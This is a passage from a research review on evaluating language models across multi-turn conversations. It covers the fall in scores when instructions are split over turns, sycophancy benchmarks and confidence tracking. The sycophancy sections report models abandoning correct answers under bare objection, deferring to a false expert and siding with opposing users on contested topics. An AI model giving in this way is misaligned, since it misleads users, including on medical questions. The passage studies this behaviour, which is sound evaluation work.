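Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was sharded, except that Cohere's Command-A scored about 28 on table captions either way. The size of the drop varied a lot, even within one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78 to 66 on Python functions and from 95 to 33 on tool calls. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the other models.

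In the first version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi gave the average relative fall as 39% in the abstract but 35% in the caption of the opening figure. The caption in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 39%, as does Microsoft's web page for the project, *Lost in Conversation*. The results support 39%, since the 15 models kept an average of 61% of the full score after sharding.

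The introduction of both versions also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative fall of only 28%. This doesn't match the scores, whose average over the six tasks falls from about 66 to 39. The single-turn average is far below 90 mainly because captions and summaries get low scores even when the whole task is given in one message.

On the joined version, the models kept about 95% of their scores on the full version. The gap is small partly because the researchers had discarded instructions whose joined version scored less than 80% as high as the full version in trial runs. But this selection can't explain the much larger drop from joined to sharded. Missing information can't explain much of that drop either, because the simulated user rarely left out part of a piece.

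In a side experiment, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave the models one piece per turn. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both did much worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, and splitting further made less difference. The instructions were unusually complex, so splitting a simpler request in two might reduce performance less.

A relative fall compares a model with itself, so it can be small even when the model does poorly in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B kept 97% of its score on table captions, but that score was only 13.7 to begin with. *TurnWise*, a benchmark that compares a model's multi-turn replies with its own single-turn replies, has the same limitation. Its comparison removes differences in general ability between models, but a model equally poor in both settings would show no gap. Evaluators should therefore report the single-turn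 score alongside the gap.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60 can mean that a model always solves 60% of the problems, or that it solves every problem 60% of the time. Ten runs per instruction make it possible to tell these apart. For the scores $S_1, \dots, S_{10}$ on one instruction, Laban and Hayashi define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S_1,\dots,S_{10}), \qquad U = A - \text{percentile}_{10}(S_1,\dots,S_{10})$$

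and average both over the instructions. Aptitude is roughly the score of a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Their worked example has ten right-or-wrong instructions with ten runs each. The model averages 90 on the full versions and 60 on the sharded ones, and the fall can come about in several ways:

| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
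| Full: nine instructions always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sharded: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded: three solved in 6 runs of 10, six in 7 of 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Sharded: three always solved, five in 6 runs of 10, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Laban and Hayashi print an unreliability of 60 for the last case, but their definition gives 50. In the second row, the model has lost the ability to solve three of the problems. In the third, it can still solve all nine, but a user can't rely on it to solve any of them.

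The real results are closest to the last row. Averaged over the 15 models, the score of a good run fell from about 76 to 65 when the instruction was sharded, while that of a bad run fell from about 53 to 15. Aptitude dropped by about 15%, and unreliability more than doubled, from about 24 points to 50. On full instructions, the stronger models were also more reliable, with an unreliability of 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sharding almost removed that advantage, raising unreliability to 50 for Gemini and 56 for Llama.

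On tasks scored only as right or wrong, the two measures exaggerate the contrast between lost aptitude and increased unreliability. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, a problem that the model solves in anywhere from two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its success rate drops from ten in ten to two in ten, the whole drop counts as unreliability and none as lost aptitude. The result is therefore best read as showing that the models seldom lost the ability to solve a problem altogether. A user who asks only once is worse off in either case, because the chance of success is lower. The distinction matters to someone who can try again, and Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong, with all the requirements in the first message.

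Even with the randomness setting at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was about 30 points on sharded instructions, compared with 3 on full ones. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word. This rarely matters in a single reply, but a different word in the first turn can change the simulated user's next message and everything after it.

### Do newer models still get lost?

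All 15 models date from April 2025 or earlier. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, gave the paper one of the conference's two top awards. They mention concerns about the age of the models but judge the conclusions still relevant. Settling the question requires tests of newer models.

Laban's team has since run the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as comparing sharded with joined versions, whereas the 39% compares sharded with full. Against the joined versions, the older models' fall was about 36%. The news report doesn't list the models or give scores for each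 task, so the 33% is provisional.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave 627 sharded instructions from the same six tasks to GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, and had usable scores on both the full and sharded versions for 2,989 pairs of instruction and model. In 977 of these pairs, about a third, the model did clearly worse on the sharded version, either failing a task it had solved in one message or losing at least 10 points out of 100 on a caption or summary. The drop depended on both the task and the model, and a high score on full instructions did not predict a small drop. However, each model ran each version only once, so some of the 977 drops are probably bad luck, and the count leaves out instructions on which the sharded version went better.

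Handa and Azad found a smaller drop on a different kind of task. They split each of 750 questions whose answers require linking several facts into parts, and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and several from the Qwen family, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. When the models answered from memory, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 23.0 to 19.0, or 17%. When they could use a search system that took the whole conversation as its query, F1 fell from 43.6 to 38.5, or 11.7%, and unreliability rose by 47%.

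The type of task may explain why these losses are smaller than 39%. Laban and Hayashi expect the largest falls where a model has to write something new rather than extract or classify information, where the instruction has at least three parts, and where each new part changes the whole answer. A model can replace its short answer to a factual question, but it may have to restructure a database query when a new condition arrives. Taking the best of several attempts also helps more when each attempt is a short guess. The models and scoring differ too, so the smaller fall isn't evidence that newer models have overcome the problem.

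When a model relies on a search system, the search can fail through no fault of the model. One of the rewritten clues reads "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", which doesn't identify "it" without the earlier messages. When the search system used only the latest message, the average loss grew from 11.7% to 16.3%. Handa and Azad call it "lost in translation" when rewording spoils the search, and "lost in conversation" when the search finds the evidence but the model fails to put it together. An evaluator who sees only the final answer can't tell these two failures apart. HippoRAG2, the best search method on full questions, also lost the most points when the questions were sharded, so single-turn scores are a poor guide to which system will lose the least when questions are spread over several turns.

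### Why the scores fall

One explanation is that models answer too early. For Python and maths, Laban and Hayashi grouped the conversations by when the model made its first complete attempt. The average score was 31 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting would help, because problems that lead a model to answer early may be harder in other ways. The grouping may also be flawed. A conversation ends at the first right answer, so if the researchers measured progress against its actual length, any first attempt that succeeded would count as late, no matter how soon it came.

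A better test would make the same model wait before attempting an answer. In the closest experiment, Laban and Hayashi warned GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose only from 59 to 60, with a gain of seven points on Python and a loss of six on tool calls. But the researchers don't report whether the warning delayed the first attempt, so this wasn't a fair test of whether waiting helps.

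A second explanation is that a model's earlier replies mislead it. In a conversation that Laban and Hayashi reproduce, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four pastries and is still adjusting their calories several turns later. The user eventually supplies the real figures for 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, which come to 85,000 calories. The model answers 45,000, which covers only the muffins.

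Correct Python functions from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than correct ones from full instructions, which suggests that models build on old attempts when they should start over. Models may also lose track of what the user said in the middle of a conversation. After eight turns of a summary task, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

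To see whether reminders help, Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user repeat the earlier pieces at every turn, or restate all of them once at the end. The average scores on four tasks were:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Joined | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded, all pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

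In the last row, the model gets everything in one message, as in the joined version, and has already had several attempts. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than in the joined version. The two conditions differ in the earlier conversation and the user's remark that the earlier answers were wrong. This is good evidence that old context hurts performance, though it can't show whether the model's replies or the user's scattered messages are responsible.

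Li and colleagues tested whether the model's earlier replies were the main cause of the loss. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. If the earlier replies were the main cause, this should have recovered most of the loss, but the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 over 2,973 conversations. The shorter context didn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the score rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

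Even the larger gain is modest compared with a fall of about 26 points in Laban and Hayashi's data, though the models and scoring differ. The gain is also a net figure, because deleting the replies removes useful work as well as mistakes, and the two effects may partly cancel out. Still, a gain this size makes it unlikely that a model's own replies account for most of the fall. Without those replies, the model still has to assemble the request from scattered messages, which seems to be difficult in itself.

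Li and colleagues then looked for individual replies that caused the failures. They chose 237 of the 977 clear failures, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there with the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On tasks marked right or wrong, 48.4% of the conversations went from failure to success at least once. These shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because each conversation had about six replacements and so about six chances to improve. If every rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the edit, 47% of conversations would show at least one success. More than half of the replacements changed nothing, so if single replies do cause failures, only some of them matter.

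A third explanation is that the model misreads what the user wants. People often leave out details, and a listener who notices will ask about them. Laban and Hayashi cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. If this explanation is right, the invented croissant was a wrong guess about the request, and the later errors followed from it. The translation result fits, since the user's aim was clear from the first message and performance did not drop. But it fits the other explanations equally well, because a translator never has to revise an earlier sentence or collect conditions from several messages.

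A researcher could test this explanation by adding a step that infers the user's intention and states it before the model replies. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced the fall this way. But such a step also gathers the scattered details in one place, which could itself explain the improvement. A better test would state the user's full aim at the start and still reveal the details one by one. If misread intent is the main cause, most of the fall should disappear.

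Training can also reduce the drop in scores. Li and colleagues cite a study that used curriculum reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks that get harder in stages, and others that trained models on conversations with the misleading history removed. This suggests that at least part of the problem comes from how developers train models, mostly on single exchanges or plain text, rather than from a fixed limit of the technology. It doesn't identify the cause, since a trained model might wait longer before answering, rely less on its old answers or keep better track of details. A smaller gap is also not always an improvement. If a model's full score dropped from 90 to 70 while its sharded score stayed at 60, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10, but the model would be no better at conversation.

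## Dialogues in which the user disagrees or argues

In these tests, the user disputes the model's answer, as in the exchange about Canberra and Sydney. The user often objects over several turns, so the evaluator can record how many objections it takes before the model changes its answer. Some evaluators send every model the same objection, which makes comparisons fair, but the objection can sound stilted. Others have a simulated user respond to whatever the model writes. This is closer to a real argument, but some models may face better arguments than others.

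### When a model gives in, and how often

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, built SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn dialogues with objections written in advance. They use two measures, averaged over dialogues. Turn of Flip is the number of turns for which a model holds the expected position before it first departs from it. (Their formula gives the turn of the departure itself, but some published averages are below 1, so the figures must count the turns before it.) Number of Flip is how often the position changes from one reply to the next:

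$$\text{NoF} = \sum_{t=2}^{5}\mathbf{1}[y_t \neq y_{t-1}]$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the model holds the expected position in reply $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator instructs three models to argue that cities should ban cars from their centres, and the user answers each of the first four replies with "I don't agree".

| Model | Replies 1 to 5 | Turn of Flip | Number of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
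| A | for, for, against, for, against | 2 | 3 |
| B | for, for, against, against, against | 2 | 1 |
| C | against in all five | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B give in after the same number of turns, but only A keeps changing its position afterwards. Model C never defends the position, so it gets the worst possible Turn of Flip and the best possible Number of Flip. A low Number of Flip is therefore a good sign only when Turn of Flip is high.

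SYCON Bench has three settings. In 100 debates, the model has to defend an assigned position, and the user repeats one sentence of disagreement that contains no argument. In 200 dialogues, the user's question takes a stereotype for granted. The user then defends it by citing personal experience, other people's experience and a study or news article, and finally suggests that the trait is innate. In the last 200, the question rests on a false factual assumption, which the user keeps reasserting. The model should challenge the stereotype or assumption in every reply. GPT-4o judged the replies of 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, including these:

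| Model | Debate, Turn of Flip | Debate, Number of Flip | Stereotypes, Turn of Flip | False assumptions, Turn of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

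The larger models hardly changed their positions in the debates, yet none of the 17 models resisted stereotypes for an average of three turns. The models had explicit instructions to hold their position in the debates, but in the stereotype dialogues they had to notice an assumption that the question only implied. A model that missed the assumption scored 0 before the user had argued anything, so the score combines failing to notice a problem with giving in to pressure. The results therefore don't show that arguments sway models more than bare disagreement does.

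Hong and colleagues tried to separate sycophancy from ignorance as reasons why models fail to correct false assumptions. When a model had not corrected an assumption at first, they asked it directly whether the assumption was true. Depending on the model, the answer was "false" in 51% to 75% of these cases, so they infer that most of the earlier failures were sycophancy, not ignorance. But guessing would get half of these questions right, and a direct question draws attention to an assumption that the model may have overlooked.

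Debate scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 turns with an ordinary prompt and 4.02 turns when told to reason as a person called Andrew. The same prompt made no consistent difference in dialogues involving false assumptions.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that training models to follow instructions makes them more sycophantic. After one objection in the debates, Qwen2.5-7B kept its position 15% of the time with this training and 71% without it. But the 72-billion-parameter model kept its position more often with the training (100%) than without it (89%). The models without this training also tended to repeat the same text from turn to turn, which would make them appear to hold their positions whatever the user said.

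### When changing an answer is correct

The debate questions in SYCON Bench have no right answer, so a model that gives in has failed to follow an instruction, but it hasn't become less accurate. When a question does have a right answer, giving in can be the best thing the model does. Whether it is depends on the first answer and on the objection, as the question about Australia's capital shows:

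| | Sound objection | Unsound objection |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (Canberra) | "Parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927." The model should accept the fact and keep its answer. | "I'm sure it's Sydney." The model should keep its answer. Switching to Sydney is sycophancy. |
| First answer wrong (Sydney) | "Parliament House is in Canberra." The model should switch to Canberra. Refusing is stubbornness. | "I'm sure it's Melbourne." The model shouldn't adopt Melbourne, but checking again may lead it to Canberra. |

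A flip rate is the share of answers a model changes after an objection, and it counts corrected mistakes together with abandoned right answers. Suppose two models each face 100 objections, 50 unsound ones to right answers and 50 sound ones to wrong answers. Each model changes 50 answers, so both have a flip rate of 50%. But one corrects all its wrong answers and ends with 100 right, while the other abandons all its right answers and ends with none.

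An evaluator could avoid this by making only unsound objections to right answers. Every flip would then be an error, but a model that never listened to anyone would get a perfect score. A better measure compares how the model treats good and bad suggestions:

$$D = P(\text{adopts} \mid \text{right suggestion}) - P(\text{adopts} \mid \text{wrong suggestion})$$

An ideal model has a $D$ of 1. Models that always agree and models that never agree both score 0, but the two probabilities distinguish them.

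### A false expert

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni tested only pressure toward wrong answers. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each in a plain version and a version that added an expert's confident claim that a particular wrong option was correct, such as a physician's claim on a medical question. The claim comes in the same message as the question, so there is no dialogue. The test measures whether a model defers to an expert before it has given an answer, which may differ from how readily it gives up an answer it has already defended.

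The main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model chose the expert's wrong option. It was 3.6% for GPT-5, 10.2% for GPT-4.1, 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80.3% for the older GPT-4 and 94.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. GPT-4 also assigned higher probability to the wrong answers it adopted than it had assigned to its original correct answers.

The follow rate overstates the expert's influence, because it includes questions on which the model chose the same wrong option without the claim. The counts for three models show how much this matters:

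| Replies out of 1,302 | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert's wrong option | 47 | 133 | 1,045 |
| – and had chosen it without the claim | 35 | 83 | 125 |
| – after a right answer without the claim | 7 | 31 | 698 |
| – after a different wrong answer without the claim | 5 | 19 | 222 |
| Went from wrong to right | 14 | 20 | 1 |

The claim moved GPT-5 to the expert's option on at most 12 questions (0.9%). GPT-5 also corrected 14 errors when given the false claim, though some of these changes may be chance variation between the two runs. Nearly all of GPT-4's follow rate, however, is due to the claim, since GPT-4 switched from the right answer to the expert's wrong one on 698 questions.

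Models may adopt the user's false claim more often when there are no options to choose from. On 100 open-ended science questions, GPT-5 adopted the false claim 14% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 27% of the time. These questions were also harder than the multiple-choice ones, so it isn't clear whether format or difficulty accounts for the increase.

Çelebi and colleagues also compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The follow rate fell by 13 points in one and 27 in the other, the reverse of what Hong and colleagues report for most of their models. The two studies used different models and kinds of pressure, so the effect of this training on sycophancy remains unclear. Because the expert in *PARROT* is never right, a low follow rate could mean either that a model has good judgement or that it ignores its users.

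### Right and wrong suggestions in turn

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, included right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Their "stick-or-switch" method turns a medical multiple-choice question into a series of challenges. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, the user offers another wrong option and asks whether the model wants to stick with its answer or switch. The model succeeds only if it holds the right answer until the wrong options run out. Its score after $T$ turns is

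$$C_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{i,t} = y_i]$$

where $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ is its choice on question $i$ at turn $t$ and $y_i$ is the right answer. The product becomes 0 at the first wrong choice and stays there.

Accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, fell from an average of 57.4% across 17 models with all the options in one message to 41.0% in the dialogue. GPT-5.2 fell by less than a percentage point from 90.5%, while GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 80.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 73.6% to 56.3%. Guo and colleagues call the loss a "conversation tax". Some of it would occur without any social pressure, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in several decisions than in one. A model that chose correctly 95% of the time at each of four turns would get all four right only 81% of the time.

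Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for much of the average loss. They ended at about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two question sets. These scores are close to the chances of getting all heads in four coin tosses (6.25%) and in three (12.5%), so the models may have been choosing between "stick" and "switch" almost at random. That would be a problem with how they handle the prompt, not a sign of agreeableness. Without these models, the average loss on MedQA shrinks from 16.4 points to about 7.5.

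In another version, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer from the options, so that the model should choose "None of the above" and keep to it. GPT-5.2 did so until the end of the dialogue on 69.5% of the MedQA questions, and GPT-4o on 41.0%. Guo and colleagues report that the models lost 32 points on average compared with a single message, but the single-message scores are identical to the accuracy scores from the earlier experiment, so the final rates are more trustworthy than the reported loss.

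The most informative experiment has two turns. The model first chooses "None of the above" over a wrong option, and the user then suggests either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often four models adopted the suggestion on MedQA and on a harder set of real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*.

| Model | MedQA, right | MedQA, wrong | *JAMA*, right | *JAMA*, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
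| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 4.2% | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 15.4% | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.7% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama look equally good when tested only with right suggestions. They respond differently to wrong ones, giving a $D$ on the *JAMA* cases of 0.73 for GPT-5.2, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for Llama. Guo and colleagues write that most models tend towards "blind switching", in which they adopt right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. But in their results, only the three Qwen3 models and the two smallest models come close to doing this on all three question sets, and the average difference between the two rates is 23 to 29 points.

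This experiment tests how a model responds to a better option that comes up later, as when a patient mentions a diagnosis that nobody had considered. It doesn't show whether models correct their own mistakes, since "None of the above" was the right choice when the model made it.

### Objections to every answer

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the user objected to every answer, right or wrong. Ten models answered 897 diagnostic cases in their own words and 1,000 questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) with "yes", "no" or "maybe". OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four objections to each answer and judged whether the model had changed it. The objections first expressed mild confusion, then repeated the claim, then offered a personal anecdote and finally openly doubted the AI. Resistance is the share of dialogues in which the model had not yet changed its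 answer after a given number of objections.

Gemini 3 Pro kept its diagnosis through all four objections in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 83%, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On PubMedQA, the figures were 50%, 17%, 16% and 14%, respectively. Sonnet changed over half of its diagnoses after the first, mildest objection. The Claude models ran without extended reasoning and with replies capped at 300 tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

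Kim and colleagues conclude that all the models are easier to sway on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous cases. In their data, however, Haiku is an exception and Sonnet hardly differs between the two. The gap is large for the other eight models, but the format may not be the cause. The judge counted a diagnosis as changed only if the new one contradicted the original, while on PubMedQA a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change. The subject matter and prompts also differed, and the "clear" questions were hard, with the models' first answers right only 40% to 75% of the time. It would be fairer to compare the same questions in both formats, as Gringras did for sycophancy without repeated objections.

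Kim and colleagues count every change of answer as sycophancy, but they also report the results by whether the first answer was right. GPT-5 initially answered 70.9% of the PubMedQA questions correctly, then changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, or about 627 right answers and 199 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Nearly a quarter of the changes counted as sycophantic were therefore changes to wrong answers that GPT-5 had given first, although some of these will have led to another wrong answer, since there are three possible answers. SycEval, an older benchmark, counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. According to Çelebi and colleagues, the first kind was more common in its results.

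It is still worrying that GPT-5 kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues measure this with a ratio, the share of wrong answers kept divided by the share of right answers kept:

$$\text{SIR} = \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{0.316}{0.116} \approx 2.7$$

A value above 1 means that the model defends its wrong answers better than its correct ones. The ratio ranged from 1.8 to 5.1 for OpenAI's models and from about 1.1 to 1.9 for Google's, and was 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that models are more confident when they are wrong. They also saw OpenAI's models answer "maybe" and then keep that answer, which is another possible cause. "Maybe" is easy to defend against doubt, so if it was usually wrong, it would raise the ratio without any difference in confidence. Counting "maybe" answers separately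 would show whether this happened.

### Opinions under argument

An evaluator can't fill in the two-by-two table for questions of politics or ethics, which have no answer key. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) instead have users argue opposite sides of the same question in separate conversations. A model that ends up agreeing with both has contradicted itself, whichever side is right. They tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, the death penalty, vaccines and free will. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for five turns, and Qwen3.5-397B judged the model's last reply.

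In one version, the user states a view and presses the model for its opinion. In the other, the user argues for the view and never asks for the model's opinion. The table gives the share of topics on which the model sided with both users, who held opposing views.

| Model | User asks for an opinion | User only argues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
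| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

According to the abstract, argument makes sycophancy two to three times as common, but the ratio of the medians is only 1.6. Part of that increase may come from the marking. When the user only argued, the model seldom stated an opinion outright, so the judge looked at whether it conceded the user's points, but a model can grant that an argument is strong without adopting its conclusion.

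Nogueira and colleagues argue that a questionnaire would record many of these models as neutral and miss how they behave in an argument. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the models a questionnaire. Their closest evidence comes from a sample of conversations in which the judge marked every turn. When the user asked for an opinion, the share of replies that took the user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth. When the user only argued, it rose from 41% to 78%. In one conversation about abortion, Opus 4.6 began by commenting on the user's points and by the fourth turn said, "I'll stop playing devil's advocate".

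Some of this movement may be a reasonable response to good arguments. To test this, the researchers had different models play the user. Against models that had been neutral on a topic, Opus 4.6 won 84% of the arguments and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, won 77%. Against models that already leaned one way, they won 71% and 59%. This 12-point gap suggests that the models with a prior view were responding at least partly to the quality of the argument. But even the weaker user won most of the time, so much of the agreement didn't depend on having the best arguments. And on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where the evidence strongly favours one side, some models still moved towards whichever side the user took.

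Haiku 4.5 gave in less than any other model in this study, yet it changed its diagnosis in 95% of cases in the study by Kim and colleagues, more than any other model there. Similarly, o3-mini held an assigned debating position for 4.97 of 5 turns in SYCON Bench but kept only 12% of its own answers on PubMedQA. The studies differ in language, subject, instructions and judge, and any of these could explain the contrasting results. A developer who picks a model because it resisted pressure in one of these tests could therefore find that it gives in often in another setting.

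## Measuring confidence at every turn of a dialogue

Counting changed answers shows when a model gave in, but not whether it was already wavering. Turn of Flip is the same for a model that loses a little confidence with each objection and for one that is certain until it suddenly switches. An evaluator can tell these models apart by measuring confidence along with every answer. When a user disputes Canberra, there are four possible results:

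| | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps Canberra | The objection had no visible effect. | The model has begun to doubt a right answer, which the answers alone don't reveal. |
| Model switches to Sydney | The new answer is wrong, and nothing warns the user. | The new answer is wrong, but the low confidence is a reason to check it. |

A useful clue from the user should usually raise the model's confidence, while an objection without evidence should hardly change it.

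### When every message adds a clue

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied helpful messages with two guessing games. The model must identify an object from answers to yes/no questions in one game and name a city from hints in the other. For example, the first four hints for Bogor, Indonesia, are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia.

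To create the dialogues, the researchers had one language model give hints about a secret answer while another guessed and said whether other answers were still possible. A dialogue ended when the guesser was right and said no other answer was possible, and the researchers discarded dialogues that never reached that point. This left 226 objects, with about eight turns per dialogue, and 223 cities, with about seven. Four other models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) then read the dialogues and made a guess after each hint.

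Zhang and colleagues set two requirements for the confidence in these guesses. It should match the share of right guesses at each stage of the dialogue, and it should rise as information accumulates. To compare dialogues of different lengths, they place turn $i$ of a dialogue with $L$ turns at the point $i/L$ and sort these points into $B$ bins. InfoECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

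$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

If 20% of guesses are right halfway through the dialogues and the average confidence there is 70%, that stage contributes a gap of 50 points. InfoECE groups answers by stage rather than by confidence, as ordinary ECE does, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if half the guesses at one stage are right, and a model gives 0% confidence to all the right ones and 100% to all the wrong ones, the gap at that stage is zero.

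For the second requirement, the researchers use Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of turns in a dialogue:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which confidence rises} - \text{pairs in which it falls}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Confidences of 20, 40, 30 and 70 over four turns give five rising pairs and one falling pair, so $\tau$ is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67. Ties add nothing to the numerator but count in the denominator, so a model that states 90, 90, 90 and 95 scores only 0.5, although its confidence never fell. This puts stated confidence at a disadvantage to token probabilities, which rarely tie, because models tend to repeat round numbers.

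Even an ideal guesser wouldn't always reach a $\tau$ of 1. Suppose it gives Jakarta a 60% chance and Bogor and Bandung 20% each. On learning that the city is inland, it rules out Jakarta and has two candidates at 50%. It knows more than before, but its confidence in its best guess has dropped from 60% to 50%. If the city had turned out to be coastal, its confidence would have gone up to 100%, so its expected confidence after the hint is $0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 100\% = 80\%$. In general, for a guesser that updates its probabilities correctly,

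$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k P(k \mid \text{hint})\bigr] \geq \max_k P(k)$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. Confidence may fall after a particular hint, then, but it shouldn't fall on average.

The researchers compared several measures of confidence, including one of their own, P(Sufficient). It shows the model its guess and asks whether the hints so far are enough to conclude that this is the only correct answer. The probability of "yes" is the confidence. P(True), by contrast, asks only whether the guess is right. The two larger models' results on the city game were:

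| Measure | Llama 70B, InfoECE | Llama 70B, $\tau$ | Qwen 72B, InfoECE | Qwen 72B, $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 | 0.17 | 67.0 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.9 | 0.03 | 68.9 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 57.6 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

Most of these InfoECE values are very poor. Llama's guesses were right 18.6% of the time and Qwen's 16.1%, so a constant confidence of zero would have given an InfoECE of about 19 for Llama and 16 for Qwen. Only P(Sufficient) with Llama did better than this baseline.

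The city game also suits P(Sufficient) unusually well, because each dialogue ends when a model judges that only one answer is left. On the object game, P(True) was slightly better calibrated than P(Sufficient) for Qwen 72B. On two sets of quiz questions whose clues get easier, agreement among samples had a lower InfoECE than P(Sufficient) in five of eight comparisons.

### Does confidence follow the information or the length?

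Confidence might rise during a dialogue simply because the dialogue is getting longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a placebo, a question and answer that reveal nothing, such as whether the city has roads. They compared average confidence before the hint, after the placebo and after the real hint. The results on the city game included:

| Model and measure | Before | After placebo | After real hint |
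|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, P(True) | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 70B, P(True) | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 72B, P(True) | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
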